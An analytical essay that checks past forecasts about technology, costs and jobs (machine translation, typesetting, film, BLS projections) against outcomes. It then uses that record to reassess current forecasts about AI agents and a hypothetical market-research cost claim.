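Predictions that cheaper translation would lead to more of it were right, and the increase has been enormous. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, reports that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users. ALPAC mentions an output of 2,400 words a day per translator, or about 530,000 in a 220-day working year. Matching Google at that pace would take roughly 23 million translators, who would cost $1.2 trillion a year at 10 cents a word.

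Nobody would have paid for most of those words. People use the service to read menus and web pages that they would otherwise have skipped or guessed at, so the volume says little about how much work translators have lost. (The output formula used for the other technologies breaks down here, since it has no answer for a price of zero.)

Revenue from machine translation is small. Colliander cites an estimate of $1.4 billion in direct sales for 2025, which leaves out ordinary AI subscriptions.

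Figures for the whole industry are less reliable. Frey writes that the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. Consumer prices rose by about 18% in those years, so the industry would have shrunk by around 6% in real terms. But the figures look too large for the United States alone. BLS counted 77,400 interpreters and translators there in 2019, and $37 billion would be nearly $480,000 for each of them. The industry figures probably include other countries or other services.

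In China, the value of the industry's output fell in 2025. Peng pointed out that the official count leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, so some of the missing revenue may have moved to them. He said Chinese companies now deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs by machine alone and about 40% by machine with post-editing.

### From too low to too high

BLS projections for interpreters and translators were too low while machine translation was poor and became too high as it improved. These are three successive ones from its careers guide:

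| Projection | Start | Projected | Actual | Projected ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–16 | 41,000 | 51,000 | 68,200 | 0.75 |
| 2008–18 | 50,900 | 62,200 | 76,100 | 0.82 |
| 2010–20 | 58,400 | 83,000 | 77,400 (in 2019) | 1.07 |

The last row uses the count for 2019 because the pandemic disrupted work in 2020. The number of translators rose by two thirds in the ten years to 2016, so anyone who expected Google Translate to have replaced them by then was badly wrong.

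*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected rapid growth in demand for translators despite better translation software, because the software was limited and a changing population would need more translation. BLS expected employment to grow 20% between 2019 and 2029, to 92,900 jobs. It later cut its growth forecasts sharply, to 4% for 2022–32 and 2% for 2023–33.

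Those cuts came after employment had started to fall. The Financial Times reports that the number of translators in the United States has fallen markedly in the past five years, and that their share of all jobs is almost 20% below its peak. If total employment has grown by 5% since that peak, the number of translators has fallen by about 16%. For the first time, their typical wage is consistently below the average for the whole economy. With three years to go, even the direction of the 2029 projection looks wrong.

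The newspaper's figures cover only employees, whereas the BLS totals include the self-employed. Growth in the newspaper's series slowed to almost nothing around 2010, but the BLS total rose by a third between 2010 and 2019. Translators leaving staff jobs to work for themselves could explain part of the difference.

BLS also puts interpreters and translators in one occupation. Hospitals and courts need interpreters in the room, and until recently software was of little use for that work. Rising demand for interpreters could therefore have hidden a fall in the number of document translators.

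### The jobs that never appeared

Employment can grow while a technology destroys jobs, as long as something else creates them faster. To measure the technology's effect, researchers have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without it. The most ambitious attempt is by Pedro Llanos-Paredes and Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford University. In 2013, Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that computers put 47% of American jobs at risk.

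*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) divides the United States into 695 local labour markets and compares those where people took up Google Translate quickly with those where they took it up slowly. It measures use of the service by the number of Google searches for it. The study period begins in 2010, when Google released Translate as a mobile app. If the app was taking work from translators, their employment should have grown more slowly where people used it more.

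Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a summary of a lecture on the study, reports that each 1% increase in use of the app was associated with about 0.7 percentage points less growth in translators' employment. In a city where their employment would otherwise have grown by 10%, an extra 5% increase in use would correspond to growth of about 6.5%.

Such a pattern could have other causes. A city with many recent immigrants probably has more searches for Google Translate and more need for hospital interpreters, which would make the app look less harmful than it is. A city full of technology companies might have many searches and also be quick to automate all kinds of office work, which would exaggerate the harm.

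Llanos-Paredes and Frey used two methods to deal with this. The first was an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much people use the app but has no other connection to translators' jobs. Researchers then look only at the variation in use that the instrument explains. The method works only if there is no other connection, which data alone can't prove. The second was a set of placebo regressions, which test for an effect where there shouldn't be one. If the app also seemed to reduce the number of plumbers, for example, something would be wrong with the comparison. Both methods supported the original result.

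Frey estimates that machine translation reduced growth in translator jobs by about 28,000 between 2010 and 2023. Spread evenly over those years, that is about 19,000 fewer jobs by 2019. BLS counted an increase of 19,000 from 2010 to 2019, so by that estimate the increase would have been about twice as large without machine translation.

The researchers also studied millions of job advertisements. In areas that used machine translation heavily, demand for workers who knew Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German grew more slowly, though the effect was weaker in IT and engineering. Advertisements only show what employers ask for, and some employers may have stopped listing a language without changing whom they hired.

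Bureau Works' *Is Google Translate replacing translators*, a post by a company that sells translation software, objects that searches for Google Translate measure the wrong thing. Ordinary people search for it to read a web page, while the large companies that buy most translation use long-term contracts and never search for it. The objection has some merit, but it doesn't explain why translators did worse in places with more searches.

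A bigger problem is that translators can work from anywhere. If a company in Chicago replaces a translator who lives in Ohio, the comparison records the software in Chicago and the lost job in Ohio, which would make the estimate too low. Because the estimate adds up local differences, it also misses any effect that hit every city equally, such as a national agency cutting its rates. The 28,000 is best read as a rough estimate of scale.

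### Freelancers

Many translators are freelancers. Studies of online platforms, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them, can measure their work directly.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study that compared language pairs before and after Google Translate improved for them. The number of routine translation jobs fell by 13 to 20%. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?* also compares languages before and after Google's neural system covered them, and reports a considerable drop that was larger for standardised work than for creative work. The two papers may describe the same data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

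*AI and Jobs* (2023) studied ChatGPT's effect by comparing translators with similar freelancers in construction design, a field the chatbot was unlikely to affect. After ChatGPT's release, the number of translation jobs each translator accepted fell by 9.0% relative to the designers.

The Financial Times reports a much larger fall, of almost 50%, in new translation projects on the main platforms in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Both figures can be right. The larger one covers a longer period and has no comparison group, so it includes any general decline in online freelancing. It also counts the projects clients posted rather than the work each translator got, so if half the translators had also left, those who remained would have had about as much work each as before.

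Evidence on income comes mostly from interviews and surveys, and the results depend on who answers. Frey cites a 2024 survey in which more than 75% of translators expected generative AI to reduce their incomes. This appears to be a survey by Britain's Society of Authors, whose translator members mostly translate books. In the same survey, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Translators who have lost work may be more likely to respond, which would raise the figure, but those who have left the trade are unlikely to respond.

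The accounts from 2026 describe actual earnings but cover very few people. Anna's company had revenue of 700,000 to 800,000 yuan a year before the pandemic and half that in 2020, when conferences stopped. It now earns 600,000 to 700,000 by specialising in medical work. Most of her losses therefore came before ChatGPT existed, and she has since recovered most of them. A beginner would have a much harder time, because machines now do the cheap, simple jobs on which translators used to learn, and clients with difficult work want someone experienced.

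The Financial Times found that many experienced translators refuse to post-edit, and that less skilled people are taking their place. Other translators have moved to new roles. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes technology-related employment in the language industry as quite healthy. Some people no longer counted as translators may be doing related work under another title, like the typesetters who became desktop publishers.

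### How late the forecasts were

How late Dostert's forecast was depends on what counts as fulfilling it. The most generous threshold is regular use by scientists. By 1963, four years after his later date, Georgetown had installed a working system at a European research centre in Italy. But ALPAC printed a sample of the system's output in which guinea pigs had become "maritime piglets" and many words were still in Russian. A fairer threshold is ALPAC's definition, useful text that no person has translated or edited. For general subjects, companies began to publish such text only after neural systems arrived in 2016, about 57 years after Dostert's later date.

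| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dostert: working translation in important areas of several languages | 1957–59 | Right about the result, about 57 years early |
| Hurd: a computer designed for translation | 1957–59 | The US Air Force was using one by 1964, but general-purpose computers won |
| ALPAC: no useful machine translation in prospect | 1976, by the ten-year rule | Right, except for weather forecasts |
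| AI researchers: as good as an untrained bilingual | 2024 | Probably right for major languages |
| Machines replace translators | 2016, by the ten-year rule | Not reached by 2026 |

Dostert was also wrong about the method. He expected linguists to write roughly a hundred rules, but the systems that finally worked learned from huge numbers of human translations, on computers that nobody in 1954 could have built. Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, made a better forecast in a letter to ALPAC. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, because computers were improving so fast, but said it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would gain the necessary knowledge.

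In 2026, twenty years after Google Translate launched, translators' share of American employment was still about four fifths of its peak. But the early forecasts about jobs may turn out to be right about the result too.

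## What the five records show together

Thirty-two predictions from the five histories are specific enough to score, though some only roughly. The table groups them by what the speaker predicted. Where a speaker gave no deadline, the ten-year rule applies. A dagger (†) marks weak evidence, such as a vague claim, an indirect measure or a count from the wrong year. For the cost forecasts, the ratio compares the predicted remaining cost with the actual remaining cost.

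| Claim | Speaker | Deadline | Result | Predicted ÷ actual | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Task cost* | | | | | |
| Typesetting 80% cheaper † | Systems analysts, 1969 | 1979 | One firm's pages 37% cheaper by 1985 | 0.3 | Over 6 years |
| Digital copies save studios $800 million a year † | Fithian, 2000 | 2010 | Each copy 90% cheaper, total unclear | – | – |
| *Product cost* | | | | | |
| Films up to 90% cheaper | Lucas, 1993 | 2003 | Average studio film up 114% | 0.05 | Not reached by 2007 |
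| World-class animation with 10% of the labour † | Katzenberg, 2023 | 2026 | No known example | – | Not reached by 2026 |
| *Output* | | | | | |
| New kinds of people make films | Coppola, 1991 | 2001 | Output took off about 2003 | – | 2–7 years |
| *Employment, in words* | | | | | |
| Musicians extinct | Ratcliffe, 1965 | 1975 | 245,000 in the US in 2000 | – | Not reached |
| Synthesisers replace session players † | US musicians' union, 1969 (implied) | 1979 | Synthesisers common after 1983 | – | 4 years or more |
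| Film professionals destroyed † | Coppola, 1991 | 2001 | Actors, directors and producers up 97% | – | Not reached |
| Model animators extinct † | Tippett, early 1990s | Early 2000s | His team kept working | – | Not reached |
| Machines replace translators † | Industry talk, 2006 | 2016 | Jobs up two thirds | – | Not reached by 2026 |
| *Employment, in numbers* | | | | | |
| 45,000 typesetting machine operators | BLS | 2000 | 13,000 | 3.4 | – |
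| 25,000 precision typesetters | BLS | 2000 | 13,000 | 1.9 | – |
| 63,300 desktop publishers | BLS | 2010 | 22,600 | 2.8 | – |
| 274,000 artists | BLS | 2000 | 287,000 | 0.95 | – |
| 301,000 designers | BLS | 2000 | 311,000 | 0.97 | – |
| 241,000 graphic designers | BLS | 2010 | 279,200 | 0.86 | – |
| 19,000 broadcast and sound technicians | BLS | 2000 | 39,000 | 0.49 | – |
| 104,000 actors, directors and producers | BLS | 2000 | 158,000 | 0.66 | – |
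| 251,000 musicians and singers | BLS | 2000 | 245,000 | 1.02 | – |
| 51,000 translators and interpreters | BLS | 2016 | 68,200 | 0.75 | – |
| 62,200 translators and interpreters | BLS | 2018 | 76,100 | 0.82 | – |
| 83,000 translators and interpreters † | BLS | 2020 | 77,400 (2019) | 1.07 | – |
| *Capability or adoption* | | | | | |
| Working machine translation | Dostert, 1954 | 1959 | About 2016 | – | 57 years |
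| A computer designed for translation | Hurd, 1954 | 1959 | In use by 1964 | – | Up to 5 years |
| No useful machine translation in prospect | ALPAC, 1966 | 1976 | True except for weather forecasts | – | – |
| AI beats an untrained bilingual † | AI researchers | 2024 | Probably true for major languages | – | – |
| Much design done on computers † | Owen, 1985 | 1990 | Looks right | – | – |
| Digital projection within five years † | Cinemark, 1999 | 2004 | Under 5% of screens in 2007 | – | 5–9 years |
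| 21,000 screens converted | SRI, 2000 | 2005 | 4,627 in 2007 | Over 4.5 | 2–8 years |
| 10,000 digital screens | Screen Digest, 2000 | 2005 | 4,627 in 2007 | Over 2.1 | 2–8 years |
| Complete change to digital projection † | Screen Digest, 2000 | 2020 | 73% by 2013 | – | – |
| Half of all screens digital | Dodona, 2007 | 2013 | 73% | 0.68 | Early |

The five records don't include claims too vague to score, such as David Goodstein's about the economics of publishing, or forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed, such as CISAC's for 2028.

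### Counting the verdicts

In the counts below, a numerical forecast is right if it came within a factor of 1.25 of the outcome. A forecast in words is right if it came true by its deadline, and late if it came true afterwards.

| | Right | Late | Wrong or not reached | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Product cost | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Employment, in words | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
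| Employment, BLS | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Capability or adoption | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Only four of the 32 predictions are about cost, and none of the four clearly came true on time. There is no dated forecast for the price of a licensed track or a translated page. Yet the cost of several tasks fell dramatically. Raw machine translation became more than 99% cheaper, as did recording a film when tape replaced film stock. A forecast of a 90% fall in those costs would eventually have been right, but hardly anyone seems to have put one on record.

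These counts are too small to give a reliable success rate. Even if forecasts about product cost normally came true half the time, two out of two would fail a quarter of the time. The BLS rows are more numerous, but they come from a single forecaster and overlap, because the three translator projections cover many of the same years. The cut-off matters less, since a factor of 1.2 or 1.4 instead of 1.25 would change one of the twelve BLS verdicts. Most of the job figures are American, so they leave out work that grew in Mumbai or South Korea.

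A more serious problem is that all five technologies succeeded. Forecasters also expected large savings from inventions that never worked or never sold, and the table leaves those forecasts out. The share of forecasts in the table that came true late is therefore probably too high, and the share that never came true too low.

### The replaced trade and the wider profession

BLS's largest overestimates were for people who mainly set type or laid out pages. Across those three rows, it projected on average 2.6 times as many jobs as there turned out to be (geometric mean). Across the other nine rows, it projected on average 0.8 times as many, so it usually underestimated the number of jobs for designers, film-makers and translators.

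People who worked in the creative industries tended to make the opposite mistake. Ratcliffe and Coppola predicted the end of whole professions, as did those who expected machines to replace translators, but those professions survived. A more modest claim about typesetters or film-negative cutters would have been much more accurate.

It is easier to identify the trade a technology replaces afterwards than in advance. BLS apparently thought broadcast technicians were being replaced, but their numbers grew. Translators are hard to classify even now because the official count combines them with interpreters.

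### Testing the explanations

The best explanation for Lucas's error is that film stock, processing and prints made up only about 6% of what a studio spent on a film. They were a larger share of the budget for people making films for $9,000, which is why those people saved so much. Jurgen (1987) saw the same pattern in desktop publishing, which was "no panacea" but particularly helped small businesses with slim budgets. Computer animation doesn't fit this explanation, because computers affected most of the work and the leading films still became more expensive.

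Cost shares also depend on which costs are counted. BusinessWeek's *Now the Print Shop Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* (1986) cites an analyst who estimated that preparing technical documents cost $300 a page by hand and less than half that by computer. The IBM subsidiary in Chicago had paid outside contractors $36.50 a page, which was 72% of its total but would be 12% of $300. If the analyst's figures were right, most of the saving must have come from steps other than typesetting, perhaps drawing and revisions.

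Quality escalation fits animation and effects best, but it explains only part of Lucas's error. According to Soloveichik's price index, even studios that never made their films more ambitious would probably have saved closer to a quarter than to 90%. In several cases, quality fell. People who read unedited machine translations or watch Chinese dramas made for $3,000 accept lower quality because the product is cheap or free.

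A high price elasticity of demand could explain why effects artists multiplied while each shot became cheaper. If shots per film rose from 60 to 3,000 while the cost of a shot fell by 90%, the elasticity was about 1.7 (ln 50 ÷ ln 10). But the extra shots are also the quality escalation just described, so using them to support both explanations would count the same evidence twice. The typesetters' record doesn't fit this explanation, since demand for printed pages did not grow nearly enough to keep them employed. The translators' record seems to fit up to 2016, but Llanos-Paredes and Frey's findings suggest that translator numbers grew despite machine translation, probably for another reason, such as demand for interpreters.

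Page layout is the clearest case of work moving to other occupations. Between 2000 and 2010 the United States lost 15,400 desktop publishers and gained 89,200 graphic designers, many of whom could do the same work. Tippett's animators also moved, from puppets to computers. The explanation doesn't fit broadcast technicians, whose numbers grew, or the Los Angeles session players, whose work went mainly to musicians in other countries. It is credible only where another occupation took on the work and grew, because otherwise anyone could defend a failed forecast by supposing that the work went somewhere nobody counted.

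The forecasts about cinema projectors and Coppola's amateurs were simply late. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, named after a forecaster who thought people overestimate technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, attributes early delays to ordinary obstacles such as procurement, training and incompatible systems. Digital music, for example, worked technically long before there were licences and payment systems for it. The delays in the table fit this explanation fairly well. At least five of the eight late forecasts were less than ten years late, and those five concerned equipment that already existed or that engineers knew how to build. Dostert's forecast was 57 years late because nobody yet knew how to make a machine translate well.

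Studio budgets kept moving away from what Lucas forecast, so his forecast was not simply late. Katzenberg's may be, but any failed forecast can be called late if no time limit is set.

On this evidence, cost share and quality escalation explain most of the errors about product cost, and lateness explains most of the errors about adoption. Errors about jobs have more varied causes, although the shift of work to related occupations explains much of what happened to typesetters and desktop publishers.

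### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight experts judge the forecasts. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts passed.

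Kahn and Wiener expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. That statement is ambiguous, but they also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, to which they assigned even odds, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser points out that this allows probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have put the main list higher. There is no contemporary forecast to compare theirs with, and the judges disagreed widely about vaguely worded items, but neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap between their expected and actual accuracy.

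The list is a useful check on the five creative cases because it includes technologies that failed, such as human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, a much higher share than for the rest. But Kahn and Wiener allowed 33 years. With that much time, nearly all the late forecasts in the table would have counted as right, though Dostert's would still have failed.

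In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argues that someone extrapolating past trends in 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in everything except electronics. Some failures had nothing to do with engineering. For example, automated grocery stores were feasible, but shoppers didn't want them.

### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen provides the best long-run evidence that better technology can add jobs for decades and then remove them. In nineteenth-century America, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. With hours and imports unchanged, that would require more than three times as many workers. The industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth later shrank from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Trade explains some of the later losses.

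The change shows up in rough estimates of the price elasticity of demand:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

These figures support high elasticity of demand as a possible cause of the boom in effects work. But even cotton's elasticity in 1810 was well below the 3.15 needed to prevent job losses when labour is half the cost and a tool saves 80% of that labour.

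The model assumes that machines make workers more productive without replacing them entirely, which has usually been true. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operators, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. New occupations have had a larger effect on where people work. Davies and colleagues report that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Moving to new work can still be painful. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) warns that workers may have to change industry and learn new skills even if mass unemployment never comes.

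### Jobs at risk since 2013

Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk from computers is probably the best-known forecast of this kind, although they said they were not estimating how many jobs firms would actually automate. According to Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019), Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning experts looked at 70 occupations and judged that computers could do every task in 37 of them. A statistical model then extended this to 702 occupations, using nine characteristics such as manual dexterity and originality. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations that the model gave a probability of at least 0.7 of being automatable.

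It would therefore be unfair to judge them wrong because 47% of jobs have not disappeared. A fairer test is whether employment did worse in the occupations with high scores. Coelli and Borland found that the scores did not help explain changes in employment from 2013 to 2018 after accounting for whether an occupation was routine and whether it was manual. They also doubted some of the experts' original judgements, such as classing accountants as fully automatable even though accountants interview staff and interpret what they find.

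In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared automation risk scores with employment changes in 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. Low-risk occupations did best, as the scores implied. But employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, although the scores implied that high-risk occupations would do worse. The averages give every occupation equal weight, so a 131% rise in the number of people working as models raised the high-risk average. Without models, that average would also be about −6%. Among occupations close to publishing, employment fell by 33% for proofreaders, who had a risk score of 0.84, and grew by 9% for technical writers, who had a score of 0.89. The data stop in 2024, and AI has become much more capable since.

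Very steep declines in employment used to be rare. A 47% fall over twenty years is a loss of roughly a quarter of the jobs each decade. BLS calculates that only 15% of occupations, most of them small, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018, and that together they had held 9% of all jobs.

### Energy forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters don't always overestimate how far costs will fall. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies against the actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and others from simple models that assume costs fall by a steady percentage each year (Moore's law) or each time total production doubles (Wright's law).

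Both the experts and the models were too pessimistic about costs. The middle forecasts were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre involved in the study. The models did better than the experts, whose ranges were too narrow and missed the actual cost much more often. But no forecast extended more than ten years ahead, and the six technologies benefited from some of the same policies, so they are not independent cases.

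The contrast with film may arise because buyers of electricity want the same product every year. A power company that gets cheaper equipment has little reason to spend the saving on making its product more elaborate. If so, the closest creative equivalents are standard items such as a cinema copy or a thousand words of raw machine translation, and the cost of those items collapsed.

### Official job projections since 2000

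Later BLS reviews make it possible to check whether the 1988–2000 projections were unusually poor. They compare BLS with a naive forecast that each occupation's share of total employment will stay the same. The last two columns add up the errors in those shares across detailed occupations, in percentage points:

| Period | Projected job growth | Actual job growth | BLS error | Naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
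| 2002–12 | 14.8% | 0.9% | – | – |
| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 19.6 | 21.1 |

BLS beat the naive forecast each time, but only by 4 to 7%. Recessions and recoveries caused much of the error in total growth. BLS correctly predicted whether an occupation would grow faster than the economy 52% of the time for 2008–18, little better than chance, and 57% of the time for 2002–12. The reviews aren't strictly comparable, partly because the 2012–22 review left out occupations whose codes had changed.

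A forecast can be accurate in total but far off in its parts. BLS had projected that combined employment in 27 occupations that writers on automation often described as threatened would grow by 7.8% between 2008 and 2018, and it grew by 7.5%. But employment of computer programmers fell by 41% instead of the projected 3%, and jobs moving freight and stock by hand grew by 28%, although BLS had projected a slight decline. Some of the programmers may have become software developers, which BLS counts as a separate occupation.

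For the group that includes most creative work (arts, design, entertainment, sports and media), BLS did slightly better than the naive forecast in the first two reviews. In the two most recent reviews, BLS found that it would have done better to assume the group's share of jobs would not change.

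## Applying the record to forecasts about AI agents

The old predictions can serve as a reference class for forecasts about AI agents, meaning a set of past cases whose results give a starting estimate for a new one. A reader first has to work out whether a new forecast is about tasks, products, output or jobs, because forecasters still mix these up.

### Four forecasts, restated

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He gave no figures for costs, but described one possible future in which the economy grows by 10% a year while a fifth of people have no work. His interest in the forecast is hard to classify, because warning about job losses also promotes his company's products as highly capable.

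The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, predicts what AI will be able to do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define it as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A company could reach that point and still keep its whole staff. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That forecast also does not cover what firms will do with such AI or what it will cost.

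Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), agree that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but expect the effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They give no date for the effects. Narayanan and Kapoor had put the largest economic effects decades away in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025).

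The consultancy McKinsey is more hopeful about jobs. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) says that the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. It estimates that 6 to 16 million workers in shrinking occupations may have to change jobs. McKinsey sells advice to companies making these workforce changes.

| Forecast | Task cost | Product cost | Output | Jobs | Deadline |
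|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Falls, by implication | – | Perhaps 10% growth a year | Half of entry-level office jobs gone | May 2030 at the latest |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can do every office task, cost not given | – | – | – | End of 2027 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Falls quickly, by implication | Lags behind | Lags behind | Disruption of unstated size | None |
| Ramírez and colleagues | Falls, by implication | – | – | More created than replaced | About 2036 |

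None of the four forecasts includes a figure for cost. They also conflict less than they seem to. AI could learn to do all office work by 2028 and still take many years to change how offices run, in which case both the AI Futures Project and Kapoor's group would be right. Amodei and McKinsey disagree most, because Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's forecast that the economy will create more jobs than it loses.

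Amodei's two numbers are also hard to reconcile. A recent count, discussed below, puts American white-collar employment at about 32 million. If a fifth of those jobs are entry-level, losing half of the entry-level jobs would put 3.2 million people out of work, or roughly 2% of the labour force. Unemployment was a little over 4% when he spoke, so it would rise to about 6%. To reach 10%, job losses would have to spread well beyond entry-level jobs, or "white-collar" would have to cover many more people. Anyone scoring the forecast should define "white-collar" now, before the outcome is known.

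### A market research report for a tenth of the cost

Suppose a vendor says in December 2026 that agents will cut the cost of a market research report by 90% in three years. The forecast is invented, but it resembles many real ones. The past errors suggest adjusting it in six steps:

1. Take a starting probability from past predictions of the same kind.
2. Estimate the cost share of the steps that agents would take over.
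3. Add the cost of checking the agents' work and redoing what they get wrong.
4. Calculate output and jobs for a range of elasticities.
5. Widen the dates by the size of past errors.
6. Update on current evidence about agents.

Among the cost predictions in the five histories, the three with a clear verdict all missed their deadlines. Three cases are too few to justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, adds one success and one failure to the count:

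starting probability = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2) = 1 ÷ 5 = 20%

This could be too high, because the histories cover only technologies that worked. It could also be too low, because energy forecasters made the opposite error and expected costs to fall more slowly than they did.

Desk work's share of the cost depends on the kind of report. In a survey report, desk work means designing the questionnaire, analysing the answers and writing. The rest of the cost pays for recruiting and rewarding respondents and meeting the client. If desk work makes up half the cost, making it 90% cheaper cuts the cost of the report by 45% (0.5 × 0.9). Analysts compile a desk report from published sources. If desk work makes up 95% of its cost and data licences the rest, the same change cuts the cost of the report by 85.5% (0.95 × 0.9).

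Neither saving reaches 90%. If the vendor means the whole report, the claim fails for the survey report, whose cost would not fall by 90% even if desk work were free. The desk report's cost would fall that much only if desk work became almost 95% cheaper. The claim could hold for survey reports if clients accepted answers from simulated respondents, which some companies already sell. Desk work would then make up about as large a share of the survey report's cost as it does of the desk report's.

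### Checks and failed attempts

The price of an agent's run is only part of what the work costs. Someone has to check the result, and if it is wrong, a person may have to do the job after all:

full cost = agent's run + checking + (1 − success rate) × cost of doing it by hand

In a hypothetical example, a piece of desk work costs $10,000 by hand, while using an agent costs $200 for the run and $800 for about a day of a senior analyst's time.

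| Success rate | Full cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | 90% |
| 90% | $2,000 | 80% |
| 80% | $3,000 | 70% |
| 46% | $6,400 | 36% |

Even if the run were free, the saving would drop below the vendor's 90% once more than one job in fifty failed. The last row uses a real success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Because the tasks are in AI research, the figure is only a rough guide to market research.

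Retrying helps if failures are random. With a 46% success rate and up to three attempts, at least one succeeds 84% of the time, and the saving rises to 66% even though the analyst has to check each attempt. In practice, an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again, so the gain is probably smaller, although a person may be able to reuse sections of a failed report. The calculation also assumes that the analyst catches every error, and translators have found that errors in fluent text are hard to see.

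A success rate of 90% seems a reasonable middle assumption for 2029. At that rate, desk work would be 80% cheaper, the survey report 40% cheaper and the desk report 76% cheaper.

### Output and jobs

No one seems to have measured the price elasticity of demand for market research. It may be low, because a company that needs one report for one decision won't buy three just because they are cheap, or higher, because many small firms have never been able to afford a report. The table uses three values for the elasticity and assumes the vendor's claimed 90% saving on desk work is accurate.

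| Report | Elasticity | Output (old level = 1) | People doing desk work (old level = 100) | Everyone working on reports (old level = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 45% cheaper | 0.5 | 1.3 | 13 | 74 |
| | 1 | 1.8 | 18 | 100 |
| | 2 | 3.3 | 33 | 182 |
| Desk, 85.5% cheaper | 0.5 | 2.6 | 26 | 38 |
| | 1 | 6.9 | 69 | 100 |
| | 2 | 48 | 476 | 690 |

Like the output formula, these figures assume a constant elasticity, an unchanged product and sellers who pass on the whole saving. They also assume that every dollar of cost is somebody's pay, which makes the job figures too high. If half of the money still spent on desk work goes to an AI company, the number of people doing that work is half the number in the table.

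The bottom row is implausible. Clients would have to buy 48 reports for every one they buy now, and they would run out of time to read them long before that. Elasticity normally falls as a market fills up, so 1 is probably a high estimate for a price cut of 85%.

If the saving on desk work is the more cautious 80% and elasticity is between 0.5 and 1, firms would produce 1.3 to 1.7 times as many survey reports and 2.0 to 4.2 times as many desk reports. They would need 26 to 33 people for every 100 who now do the desk work on survey reports, and 41 to 83 for every 100 who do it on desk reports. The loss is larger for survey reports because their price falls less, so demand for them grows less.

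Quality escalation could make these forecasts wrong, because a client who has always paid $20,000 for a survey of one country may keep paying $20,000 but ask for it to cover six.

### How far to widen the dates

Most of the late forecasts in the five histories were less than ten years late, so the slow end of the range for the vendor's forecast is 2039. Forecasts about AI itself are a better guide to the middle of the range. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 75%, three years of predicted progress would take four, which moves the vendor's deadline from the end of 2029 to the end of 2030.

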